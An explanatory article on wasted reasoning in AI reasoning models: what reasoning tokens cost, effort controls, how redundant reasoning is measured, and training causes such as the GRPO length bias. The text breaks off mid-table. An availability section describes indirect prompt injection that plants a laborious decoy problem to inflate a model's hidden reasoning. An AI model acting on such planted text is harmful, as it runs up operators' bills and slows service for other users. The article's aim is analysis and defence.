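# Wasted reasoning in AI models: measuring it, how attackers exploit it, and setting reasoning budgets

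## How a reasoning model spends compute, and who pays

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work before it answers. This improves results in mathematics, programming and other tasks where a first approach often fails, and most leading models now work this way. The extra work is expensive, and some of it adds nothing. A model may write pages on a question that needed one line, or keep checking an answer that was right from the start. Reasoning that stays on the task and ends normally, but continues after it stops being useful, is usually called overthinking. Because the input affects how long a model reasons, outsiders can also cause this waste deliberately, to run up a bill or slow a service for its other users. Operators therefore have to set a reasoning budget, which is a limit or target for how much reasoning to allow.

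### Tokens and traces

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, estimates that an average web page of 10 kilobytes is about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token. A model generates its output one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a preset limit.

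A reasoning model first generates reasoning tokens, the pieces of its intermediate work, and then the answer. The sequence of reasoning tokens for one request is called the reasoning trace. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this process as two random draws. Given a prompt x, the model samples a trace r from the distribution p(r | x), and then an answer y from p(y | x, r). Because the answer depends on the trace as well as the prompt, it can be better or worse depending on the quality of the reasoning. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web search or a code editor, can reason again after each tool call.

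Nothing in this procedure fixes the length of r. The model's own outputs determine when it stops, and those outputs depend on what it has read, so two requests of equal length can use vastly different amounts of compute. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude "decides for itself whether to think and how much". An operator can raise or lower the amount, but it ultimately depends on how the model interprets each request. Because the draws are random, even the same request can produce a short trace one time and a long one the next.

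An operator cannot predict the bill for a reasoning model from how hard the questions look to people. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) measured the average length of reasoning traces from three early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923 reasoning tokens on average, while simple Sudoku puzzles took 21,080. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models use the most tokens on tasks with many small steps that they can check one by one, because each check is an occasion to go back and try again.

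### What a request costs

As a first approximation, Liu and colleagues treat the provider's cost for a request as proportional to all the tokens in it:

cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

Here κ is the average computation, memory and energy used per token. The operator knows the size of the input and can usually guess the size of the answer, but the middle term is unpredictable and, on hard problems, often by far the largest.

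A single rate hides the difference between reading and generating. A model reads its prompt in the prefill phase, when the chips can work on all the input tokens at once. It generates its output in the decode phase, when each new token has to wait for the one before it. For every new token, the chips must again fetch the model's parameters and the stored results for all the earlier text from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

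OpenAI and Anthropic charge for reasoning tokens as output, which costs five times as much as input for the three models below. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most capable model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol, its everyday model, at $2 and $10. The software developer Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that Astra costs the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

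Take a request with 500 input tokens, 8,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, at the $8 and $40 rates:

| Part of the request | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Input | 500 | $8 | 0.4 cents |
| Reasoning | 8,000 | $40 | 32.0 cents |
| Answer | 300 | $40 | 1.2 cents |
| Total | 8,800 | | 33.6 cents |

Reasoning makes up 96% of the output and 95% of the bill. The reasoning trace is as long as three average web pages, while the answer is a paragraph or two. Without reasoning, the same exchange would cost 1.6 cents, so reasoning makes it 21 times as expensive. A million such requests would cost $336,000 with reasoning and $16,000 without it. Some of the extra spending improves the answers and some is wasted, and measurement is needed to tell how much is wasted.

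The simple formula understates the cost of very long traces. To avoid recomputing everything at each step, a model keeps a key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every token so far. The cache grows with each token, and generating the next one normally means reading all of it. For n generated tokens, an input of length L and a model of internal width d, Liu and colleagues put the work of the decode phase on the order of

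n·L·d + n²·d + n·d²

The first two terms come from attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, and the last comes from the rest of the network. The squared term grows fastest as the model generates more tokens. Suppose that generating a token requires one cache read for each token before it. A 300-token answer to a 500-token prompt then needs about 195,000 reads. Adding 8,000 reasoning tokens before the answer raises the total to about 38.6 million, which is nearly 200 times as many reads for 28 times as many generated tokens.

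Long reasoning traces also slow the service for other customers. A request occupies cache memory until it finishes, so fewer requests fit on the same chips and new ones wait. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that requests share both cache capacity and scheduling software, so a request that needs a lot of computation affects other customers too. Liu and colleagues simulated a service in which 10% of the traffic consisted of prompts built to provoke long reasoning, with responses capped at 32,000 tokens. Those prompts took 64.3% of the computing time and cut ordinary users' throughput roughly in half. The simulation involved a deliberate attacker, but the scheduler would treat accidental overthinking the same way.

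### Who pays, and what they can see

Under per-token billing, the customer pays for every reasoning token. Developers who use a model through its programming interface (API) have long paid this way, and large companies are starting to buy finished products on the same terms. OpenAI has replaced per-message charges with per-token charges in eligible Enterprise agreements. According to its rate card, a higher effort setting doesn't change the price per token but can change the number of tokens used, and therefore the total charge.

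The totals have surprised some buyers. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an employee at one business spent more than $150,000 on tokens in a month, and that Uber capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. These figures cover all use of coding tools and other systems, so they don't measure spending on reasoning alone.

With a flat subscription, the user pays the same whether the model reasons for a second or for ten minutes, and the provider covers any extra cost. In June 2026 Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's Pro plan cost $200 a month and that GPT-5.5's API price was $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At that price, $200 would buy about 800 requests of the size in the table. A subscriber who sends more than that pays less than an API customer would for the same requests, though the provider's own cost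 is lower than its list price by an unknown margin. Usage limits shift part of the burden back to the user, since longer reasoning uses up the allowance sooner. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promotes its newest models partly by saying that they need fewer output tokens and so let people do more within their limits. On a free tier the provider pays the whole cost, and only usage limits hold it down.

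Many services combine the two arrangements. A company builds an assistant on another developer's model, pays for it by the token, and offers it to the public free or for a fixed fee. Kumar and colleagues single out such companies as exposed. The user has no financial reason to care how long the model reasons, the model's developer earns more when it reasons longer, and the company in the middle pays for the extra tokens. Flat pricing also lets an attacker cheaply impose large costs on a provider.

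Customers often pay for reasoning they cannot read. OpenAI's API provides summaries instead of raw reasoning tokens. According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, customers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and they pay for the full trace in both cases. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. Kumar and colleagues give two further reasons for hiding traces: long working notes get in the way of the answer, and competitors could use them to train their own models. Both companies report the number of reasoning tokens with each API response. In a sample response in Anthropic's documentation, 312 of the 348 output tokens are reasoning tokens. An operator can therefore see that a trace was long, but without the text has little way to tell whether the length was useful.

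### The controls that developers offer

Current models adjust their reasoning automatically, and operators influence this mainly by setting an effort level. Anthropic describes a scale for Claude that runs from low, where the model skips reasoning on simple tasks, through medium and high (the default) to xhigh and max, where it always reasons with no constraint on depth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same five names for that model. The effort level is a request for more or less work and doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens.

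| Control | What it does | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort level | Makes reasoning more or less frequent and deep | No |
| Output token limit | Stops generation at a set number, counting reasoning and answer together | Yes, for each request |
| Switching reasoning off | Removes the trace | Yes, but several leading models do not allow it |
| Numerical reasoning budget | Sets a token figure for the trace alone | Newer Claude models reject it |

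The cost difference between adjacent levels can be large. Willison asked GPT-6.2 Astra for the same drawing, a pelican on a bicycle, at several settings. It cost 11.55 cents at high, 17.70 cents at xhigh and 88.71 cents at max. On the older GPT-6 Astra, whose output tokens cost a quarter more, the max drawing cost 63.21 cents. The newer model must have generated about three-quarters more tokens at that setting, even though it used fewer at high. One drawing per setting is weak evidence about typical costs, but it shows that a model with a lower price per token, or one its developer describes as more efficient, can still cost more at a given level.

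Only the token limit sets a firm ceiling. OpenAI's current models can generate up to 128,000 tokens per request, which would cost $5.12 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Operators can set a lower limit, but it covers reasoning and answer together. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the customer pays for the tokens but gets no answer. For this reason, OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output until they know what their own requests need. In an agent, the limit applies to each call to the model, so a task with fifty calls can use up to fifty times the limit.

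Operators have lost some older controls. Anthropic no longer lets them switch reasoning off or set a numerical budget for it on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. They can still switch it off on Claude Haiku 5.5 when effort is set to high or below. The defaults have also changed. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, written for Amazon's cloud customers, warns that an application moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 starts to incur charges for reasoning even if its requests stay the same, because the older model reasons only when asked and the newer ones reason without being asked.

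Changing the effort level mid-conversation can add to the cost. Anthropic stores the earlier part of a conversation so that later requests can reuse it cheaply, and a new effort level invalidates the stored copy. In the company's demonstration on Claude Opus 4.8, switching from high to medium meant processing 3,546 stored tokens again. At that model's rates, writing tokens to the store costs at least 12.5 times as much as reading them back. In mid-2026, Anthropic advised choosing one level per conversation and making any further adjustment by asking, in a message, for careful thought or a direct answer.

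### Availability and integrity

Text from someone other than the operator may also lengthen or shorten a trace. A model takes in its instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, and it does not reliably tell apart their levels of authority. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to redirect it. Kumar and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker alters the prompt itself, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants text in an outside source that the model may retrieve. In their own attack, the planted text contains a laborious but harmless problem, which the model works on in its hidden trace before answering the user's question correctly.

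A slowdown attack is any input or tampering meant to make a model or agent use far more compute than its task needs. Security specialists would class it as an attack on availability. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology taxonomy, which Gu and colleagues follow, an integrity attack changes what a system outputs, while an availability attack makes the system less usable, for example by making it slow or too expensive to run. Unlike the familiar denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with traffic, a slowdown attack can consist of a few well-formed requests of ordinary size that each trigger a disproportionate amount of work. Filters that count requests or measure their size may therefore miss it, and so may checks on answer quality, because the answers can stay correct. Whether the extra work brings a service down depends on its spare capacity, its existing limits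 and how it handles late responses.

Wasted reasoning can also affect the integrity of a model's answers. The answer depends on the reasoning trace, so a model that keeps working after finding the right answer may end up with a wrong one. The amount of reasoning can also affect how easily planted instructions mislead the model. Reducing reasoning can make answers worse too. Anthropic warns that steering Claude to reason less often may lower quality on tasks that benefit from reasoning. Operators who cut traces to keep a service fast and affordable therefore need to check the quality of the answers.

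## Measuring how much of the reasoning is wasted

Most published figures measure waste in hindsight, counting a token as wasted if it came after the model had reached the answer it went on to give. An operator deciding whether to cut reasoning needs to know the expected waste instead, which counts a token as wasted if its likely benefit, judged when the model generated it, was worth less than the compute it used. The hindsight measure is more common because it is easier to calculate.

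The two measures give different results for a check that finds no error. Suppose a model adds up an invoice correctly, then adds it up again and gets the same total. In hindsight, the second addition was wasted. But if the model gets one invoice in fifty wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which one, adding twice will usually catch the error. If a wrong total costs far more than fifty extra additions, every invoice is worth checking, even though most checks will find nothing.

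In general, continuing for n more tokens is worthwhile when

(chance of correcting a wrong answer − chance of spoiling a right one) × cost of an error > n × price per token

If the answer in a 6,000-token trace settles at token 3,200, the remaining 2,800 tokens are 47% of the trace. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, which is also the output price of GPT-6.2 Sol, they cost 2.8 cents. If reasoning past this point corrects a net 2% of answers over many similar traces, each net correction costs $1.40 (2.8 cents ÷ 0.02), and the extra reasoning is worth paying for when an error costs more than that. The hindsight measure gives 47% whether the task is recommending a film or checking a contract, although a poor recommendation probably costs less than $1.40 and a wrong figure in a contract costs much more.

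### Finding where the answer settles

Research on the problem goes back to December 2024, when Chen, Xu and colleagues published *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They examined complete responses and found redundant reasoning after a solution had appeared, particularly on simpler problems. Later studies mostly locate that point with trial answers:

1. Let the model finish its reasoning trace and save it.
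2. Cut the trace into steps, for example at blank lines or after a fixed number of tokens.
3. At each cut, keep only the text so far, close the reasoning and make the model answer immediately.
4. Find the earliest cut, k*, at which the trial answer matches the final answer or the correct one.
5. Count the reasoning tokens after k*.

If L(k) is the number of reasoning tokens up to cut k, and n is the end of the trace, then

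redundant share = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

For the trace above, this gives 1 − 3,200 / 6,000, or 47%.

*CALM* (2026) limits each trial answer to 30 tokens and ignores differences in capitalization, spacing and formatting when comparing answers.

The result depends on the test used in step 4. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, count all reasoning after the first trial answer that matches the final one as redundant, even if the model abandons that answer and later returns to it. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, avoids counting such detours by requiring every later trial answer to match as well. Neither test depends on whether the answer is correct. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, look for the first correct trial answer. This requires an answer key, but it lets them separate harmless extra reasoning from reasoning that loses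 a correct answer.

Sampling matters too, because a model can give different trial answers from the same cut. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, therefore generate 16 trial answers at each cut and calculate the fraction that are correct. Their k* is the earliest cut where this fraction reaches its highest value. When they recalculated the redundant share with fewer trial answers, it rose:

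| Trial answers per cut | Redundant share |
| ---: | ---: |
| 4 | 74.7% |
| 8 | 69.1% |
| 12 | 66.2% |
| 16 | 64.3% |

Luck explains the pattern. If a model would answer correctly 80% of the time from some early cut, it has a 41% chance of getting four out of four trial answers right, but only a 3% chance of getting sixteen out of sixteen. A lucky perfect score looks like the best the model can do, so k* is set too early. The share was still falling at sixteen trial answers, which suggests that more would lower it further.

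The spacing of the cuts can raise or lower the measured waste. Lorup cuts every 2,048 tokens, so an answer may settle up to 2,048 tokens before the cut that reveals it. Traces shorter than 3,072 tokens get no cuts and count as having no waste. Both choices lower the measured waste. Closer cuts show more precisely where the answer settles but allow more lucky matches. On a four-option multiple-choice question, random guesses at four cuts would match the final answer at least once 68% of the time. Lucky matches inflate measured waste much more under a first-match test than under Lorup's. Guan and colleagues cut their traces about every 256 tokens. They also tried finer and coarser divisions but didn't generate new trial answers at those cuts, so the effect of spacing on their redundant share is unknown.

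Searching the trace for the answer takes less compute because it requires no extra generation, but the result depends heavily on what counts as an appearance of the answer. *DoubtLess* (2026) splits each trace where the correct answer first appears in the text, and two annotators marked that point by hand in 39 traces as a check. Lorup searched two models' traces for explicit statements of the final answer, such as a boxed result, that no later statement contradicted. Only 5–11% of tokens came after such a statement, whereas trial answers on the same models gave a redundant share of 41–64%. A model can often give its final answer long before it states it as a conclusion.

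### How much reasoning comes after the answer

Min and colleagues tested five open models on mathematics and science questions. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. For most of the models, that matching answer had appeared by 40–60% of the way through the trace on half of the questions.

Lorup found a larger share in a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, despite using the stricter test. On 1,276 hard problems, 54% of reasoning tokens came after the answer had settled. On a second set of 2,275 problems, which included science, logic and programming as well as mathematics, the figure was 64%. Half of all the traces had settled within the first 36% of their length. In traces that finished with a wrong answer, 59% of the tokens came after the model had settled on it, so an answer that stays the same through long checking can still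 be wrong.

The largest measurement is OTBench, a benchmark that Guan and colleagues released in October 2026. They collected 16 traces from each of six open models on each of 963 questions, for a total of 92,448 traces and 0.58 billion reasoning tokens. Generating 16 trial answers at every cut brought the total to 70.5 billion tokens, about 120 times as many. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after k*.

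| Task | Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | Redundant share |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 13,121 | 13% | 67% | 57% |
| MATH500 (mathematics of mixed difficulty) | 3,678 | 69% | 95% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5,668 | 37% | 63% | 61% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10,659 | 26% | 62% | 60% |

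Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 36% to 72%, even though most of it was redundant by this measure. The redundant share was highest on MATH500, where the models could answer most questions without reasoning. Across models, it ranged from 41% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which wrote about twice as much.

Two traces from the same model on the same question differed by 20 percentage points on average, so an operator can't learn much from a single trace. The average over many questions is much steadier. When Guan and colleagues kept only two traces per question, that average nearly always stayed between 63.9% and 64.8%.

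Questions that a model never gets right complicate all these figures. When accuracy is zero at every cut, OTBench places the highest accuracy at the very beginning, so it counts the whole trace as redundant. Caldarella and colleagues treat the whole trace as necessary. Lorup starts counting redundancy when the wrong answer settles. Comparisons of redundant shares on difficult tasks should therefore use separate figures for solved and unsolved questions.

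*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) compared reasoning budgets from 256 to 4,096 tokens with a ceiling of 10,000. Accuracy levelled off early on two easier sets of mathematics problems, but many AIME traces failed to converge on an answer at any budget. If waste is measured by how early a trace matches its final answer, these traces show little waste, even though the operator has paid for every token and got nothing useful.

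### How much of it was avoidable

If Qwen3.5-9B could stop each trace where its answer settled, it would give the same answers with 35–44% of its usual tokens. But identifying that point requires knowing the final answer. Lorup also tested a rule that doesn't require the final answer and stops when three trial answers in a row agree. This rule reduced accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the hard problems and 2.4 points on the second set.

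These losses let us estimate the cost of each correct answer gained by reasoning to the end. On the hard problems, the rule saved about 9,300 tokens per question, which would cost 9.3 cents at $10 per million. Continuing to the end gave correct answers on another 9.2% of questions, so each additional correct answer would cost about $1.01. On the second set, it would cost about $2.10. Much of the reasoning that looks redundant in hindsight would be worth paying for wherever an error costs more than a dollar or two.

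Early agreement among trial answers is a poor guide because models often repeat a wrong answer before correcting it. In Min and colleagues' tests, the first answer to appear three times in a row was wrong 64% of the time. In 55% of those cases, the model reached the right answer when left to finish. Their steps are short, so three in a row may cover only a few hundred tokens. Lorup's third trial answer comes after 6,144 tokens, which may partly explain why Lorup's rule did less damage.

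Some of the later reasoning was avoidable even in expectation. Lorup trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own shortest correct traces, plus a small share of answers it had worked out again from several attempts. The resulting model, Concise-9B, generated 34% fewer tokens on 8,983 problems not used in training. It answered 82.0% correctly, compared with 82.2% for the original, which is well within the study's margin of one percentage point. On the two sets where Lorup used trial answers to compare the models, 86% of the reasoning that disappeared had come after the answer settled. The same training saved only 1–4% of tokens on Olmo-3-7B-Think, which already wrote much shorter traces.

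Operators can estimate expected waste without seeing a trace by running the same questions at two effort levels, grading the answers, and dividing the extra cost per question by the gain in accuracy. If the higher level uses 3,000 more tokens per question and gets one more answer right in every hundred, each additional correct answer costs $3 at $10 per million tokens. Small gains take many questions to detect. Even with 8,983 problems, Lorup's 95% interval for the difference in accuracy ran from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.36.

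### Where these figures may not apply

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, most of them far smaller than the leading commercial ones. To collect trial answers, researchers have to cut a reasoning trace and restart the model from the cut, which they can't do as customers of OpenAI and Anthropic because they don't receive the raw traces. The redundant share ranged from 41% to 74% within OTBench alone, so these results provide little basis for assuming a particular figure for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

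The tasks are also narrow. Most are mathematics problems, and almost all have a single answer that software can check. A long report or an agent's work on a company's files may have no single answer, and then the redundant share would have no clear meaning. An operator could still compare the quality of the finished work at different effort levels.

Token counts also leave out work that a model does without writing it down. Caldarella and colleagues tested five models on questions about images and diagrams, including mathematical ones. Many of the questions the models solved needed no written reasoning, because the models could already answer them correctly at the first cut, before the trace began. The necessary calculation took place inside the network as it read the question and produced the answer. The same can happen at any later cut, where a correct trial answer shows that the model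 can answer from that point, but the text so far may not contain the solution. The redundant share therefore measures how much paid-for text the model could have left out, not how much computation the answer required.

Forcing a model to answer can also lower its accuracy. Lorup found that, even with the same model, traces that ended naturally were more accurate than trial answers forced at the same length. A model may therefore be able to stop somewhat earlier than trial answers suggest.

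### Underthinking

A model that answers with its first guess has a redundant share of zero, but it may still be reasoning badly. It may be making the opposite error, underthinking, which means stopping or dropping a promising line of work too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues examined underthinking in early 2025 in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. Measures of redundancy don't detect it because they cover only the reasoning a model did. To find it, researchers have to change the amount of reasoning and see whether the answers change.

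One way to measure waste is to cut reasoning short and see how much accuracy falls. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) ended each reasoning trace from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 after its first step by inserting a statement that the reasoning was finished. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 93.8%, while token use fell by 71%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 63.3%, a loss of six questions out of 30.

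The model also presumably kept working in its answer after its reasoning ended, because it still used an average of 10,817 tokens per AIME question, about half its usual number. An operator who counts only reasoning tokens would miss this, so tests of shorter reasoning should compare total output.

The other approach is to let interrupted traces continue. Lorup's main tests stopped reasoning at 32,000 tokens, and 213 of Qwen3.5-9B's traces on the hard problems reached that limit. Extending them to as many as 80,000 tokens produced 32 more correct answers. At $10 per million tokens, the extra reasoning would cost at most $102, or about $3.20 per additional correct answer. That is more than each correct answer from later reasoning cost in the earlier comparison, but it is still cheap if an error is expensive.

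Training the model to be brief also made it less accurate than the original when both had a longer token limit. Concise-9B had matched the original on the hard problems at 32,000 tokens, but with up to 80,000 it solved 25 fewer of the 1,276. Fifteen of those 25 were competition mathematics problems, where the original model often reached the right answer late in a long trace. A low token limit hides this difference because it cuts off those traces before they reach the right answer.

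Both approaches test externally imposed limits. To find out whether a model stops too early on its own, a tester would have to make it continue past its normal ending and grade the new answer. Abandoned lines of work are even harder to identify. If trial answers become more accurate and then less so, the model may have dropped a good approach or made a mistake while following it. A tester would have to read the trace to tell which.

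## Finding out why a model reasons too long

Long traces have several causes, which need different remedies. An operator can add a missing fact to a request, but can only work around a habit the model learned in training. The evidence for these causes varies in strength. In some experiments, researchers changed the suspected cause and the traces became longer or shorter. Other studies found only that a feature is common in long or wrong traces, which could mean that hard questions produce both the feature and the long or wrong traces.

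### Training rewards

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the text of the better ones more probable. A common scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 50,000 tokens as after 500. Training under this rule therefore favours any extra check that makes a correct answer even slightly more likely, however many tokens the check uses.

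Some training methods also favour long wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced this bias to the formula behind group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that DeepSeek used for its R1-Zero model. GRPO generates a group of G responses to the same question and gives each response an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it scored than the others:

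A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training then adjusts the model to increase this quantity, averaged over many questions:

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min(ρ_i,t · A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in response i, and t is a token's position in the response. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model generated it, and the clipping keeps each update small. The bias comes from the factor 1/|o_i|, which divides a response's advantage among its tokens. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

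The correction, called Dr. GRPO, removes 1/|o_i| and stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, writes the corrected objective as

J = (1/G) Σ_i Σ_t min(ρ_i,t · A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i), with A_i = R_i − mean reward

Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right twice. Leaving aside ρ and 1/G, each token receives the following weight:

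| Response | Tokens | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Right, short | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.5 |
| Right, long | 10,000 | +0.0001 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, short | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, long | 10,000 | −0.0001 | −0.5 |

The two columns use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column. Under GRPO, training discourages each token of the long wrong answer a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one. Among right answers, GRPO instead favours short ones. Dr. GRPO weights all tokens in right answers equally, and does the same for tokens in wrong answers.

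Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the correction by training the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with both methods. Responses grew longer under both as the model improved. Under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Because the researchers changed the objective themselves, this is causal evidence that the bias lengthens responses. But the bias explains only part of the length, since responses also grew under Dr. GRPO. The researchers found the same flaw in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older method. These implementations also divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it.

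The size of the effect depends on the training run. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is modest in GRPO when right and wrong attempts are roughly balanced, and stronger in a later method, GSPO. When most attempts are wrong, the pressure towards length dominates. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right ones, which fits this account.

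GRPO also gives a whole response one score. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, GRPO penalises the useful work along with the mistake. The paper's alternative, DASH, scores each stretch of reasoning by whether it leads to a right or wrong intermediate answer, and gives less credit each time the model reconfirms the same right answer. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 58.1% to 59.5%, although accuracy fell on one of them.

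An operator can't tell from a single trace whether training caused its length, but can compare many attempts at the same question. If wrong attempts run much longer than right ones, that is a sign that training is the cause. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO's averaging. The pattern isn't proof, because an attempt that goes wrong early may simply need more work. If the developer has published the training code, the operator can also check whether it divides the loss by response length.

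### Failure to stop at a right answer

A model's internal activity can indicate that it has found the right answer well before it stops reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* with a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They split reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another model mark each intermediate answer right or wrong, and trained the probe to predict those marks.

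The probe's confidence was usually close to the actual share of right answers, differing by 10 percentage points or less on average in 21 of 24 combinations of model and question set. The probe could also partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. For one model, its predictions were correct up to 79% of the time. When it was given just the first tenth of the text leading up to an answer, its accuracy was only 14 points lower.

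Zhang, Chen and colleagues then stopped the reasoning once the probe's confidence reached a set threshold. On a set of mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model had 88.6% accuracy when left to finish. With a threshold of 0.9, it was just as accurate and used 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of tokens and lowered accuracy to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% using the probe for a similar number of tokens.

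These results show that the model could have stopped earlier, but they don't establish why it continued. The researchers needed an answer key to train the probe, and the signal it detects may not affect when the model stops. The probe also needs training on questions similar to those it will be used on. When one was trained on school arithmetic, its confidence estimates were off by 25 points on average on AIME competition problems.

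Researchers have located some of the components that one reasoning model uses to check its work. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a number puzzle and found that disabling as few as three attention heads turned off its self-verification. This is causal evidence about how one narrow model checks its work, but it doesn't explain why models check too often.

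In a trace, this failure looks like the same answer repeated several times with no new calculation or correction in between. A repeated wrong answer looks the same, so an operator should check whether the answer is correct before treating the repetition as waste.

### Conflict with a first guess

The model may do this extra checking because its reasoning contradicts its initial guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then compared these guesses with the answer the model gave after reasoning normally. Across three models and three of their question sets, traces were 21–43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses were further from the reasoned answer. On logic questions, for example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,214 tokens in that half and 2,966 in the other.

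Harder questions could produce the same pattern, since they can lead to both bad guesses and long reasoning. Dang and colleagues therefore counted the tokens the models used before first reaching an answer. That count was nearly the same at every level of disagreement, so most of the extra length came after the first answer, during checking.

They also ran two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model. In one, they deleted the question from the model's input once it reached its first answer, so it had only its own reasoning to continue from. This removed 31–53% of the tokens that normally followed. On the 2024 AIME, the average response fell from 10,796 tokens to 7,706, and the model solved one more of the 30 problems. On the 2025 AIME it solved three more, largely because it no longer got stuck repeating itself. But deleting the question also removes the text a model needs to check its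 answer properly, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the guess.

The other experiment changed the guess itself. Dang and colleagues took letter-counting questions that the model guessed accurately, then trained it on statements giving wrong answers to them. Its responses became 28% longer than those of a model trained on unrelated wrong statements. For questions it guessed poorly, training on the right answers made responses 31% shorter. This is the best evidence that a conflicting guess causes longer reasoning, though it comes from one model on a simple task.

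The guess probably keeps influencing the model because the model returns to the question. Just before the model wrote a reflective word such as "wait", its attention to the question rose to more than four times the usual level. In a trace, an operator may see the model reach a result, restate the question and start again without identifying an error.

Researchers can also shorten reasoning by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it generates text. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that carrying out a step, reflecting on it and changing approach correspond to different directions in that activity. Pushing a model towards carrying out steps suppresses excessive deliberation. When Dang and colleagues applied one steering method, SEAL, to the letter-counting questions, traces became 38% shorter where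 the guess was close and 34% shorter where it was not. Accuracy rose from 73.4% to 77.4%.

Steering changed how much the model reflected, but it didn't remove the influence of the first guess. Traces on questions with poor first guesses were 31.5% longer than the rest before steering and 38.5% longer after it. Training the model on short solutions narrowed the gap slightly, but the same kind of training cut accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 63.3% to 50.0%.

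### Missing or contradictory information

A model may also reason for a long time because the question has no valid answer. A customer might ask when a parcel will arrive without giving the dispatch date, or an application might send a template with an empty field. Any answer the model tries will fail a careful check, so it has no obvious place to stop unless it asks for the missing fact or declines to answer.

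Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested this by removing one necessary number from each of 582 school arithmetic problems. They compared the responses with those to the complete problems:

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number removed | Increase | Noticed the gap and declined or asked |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
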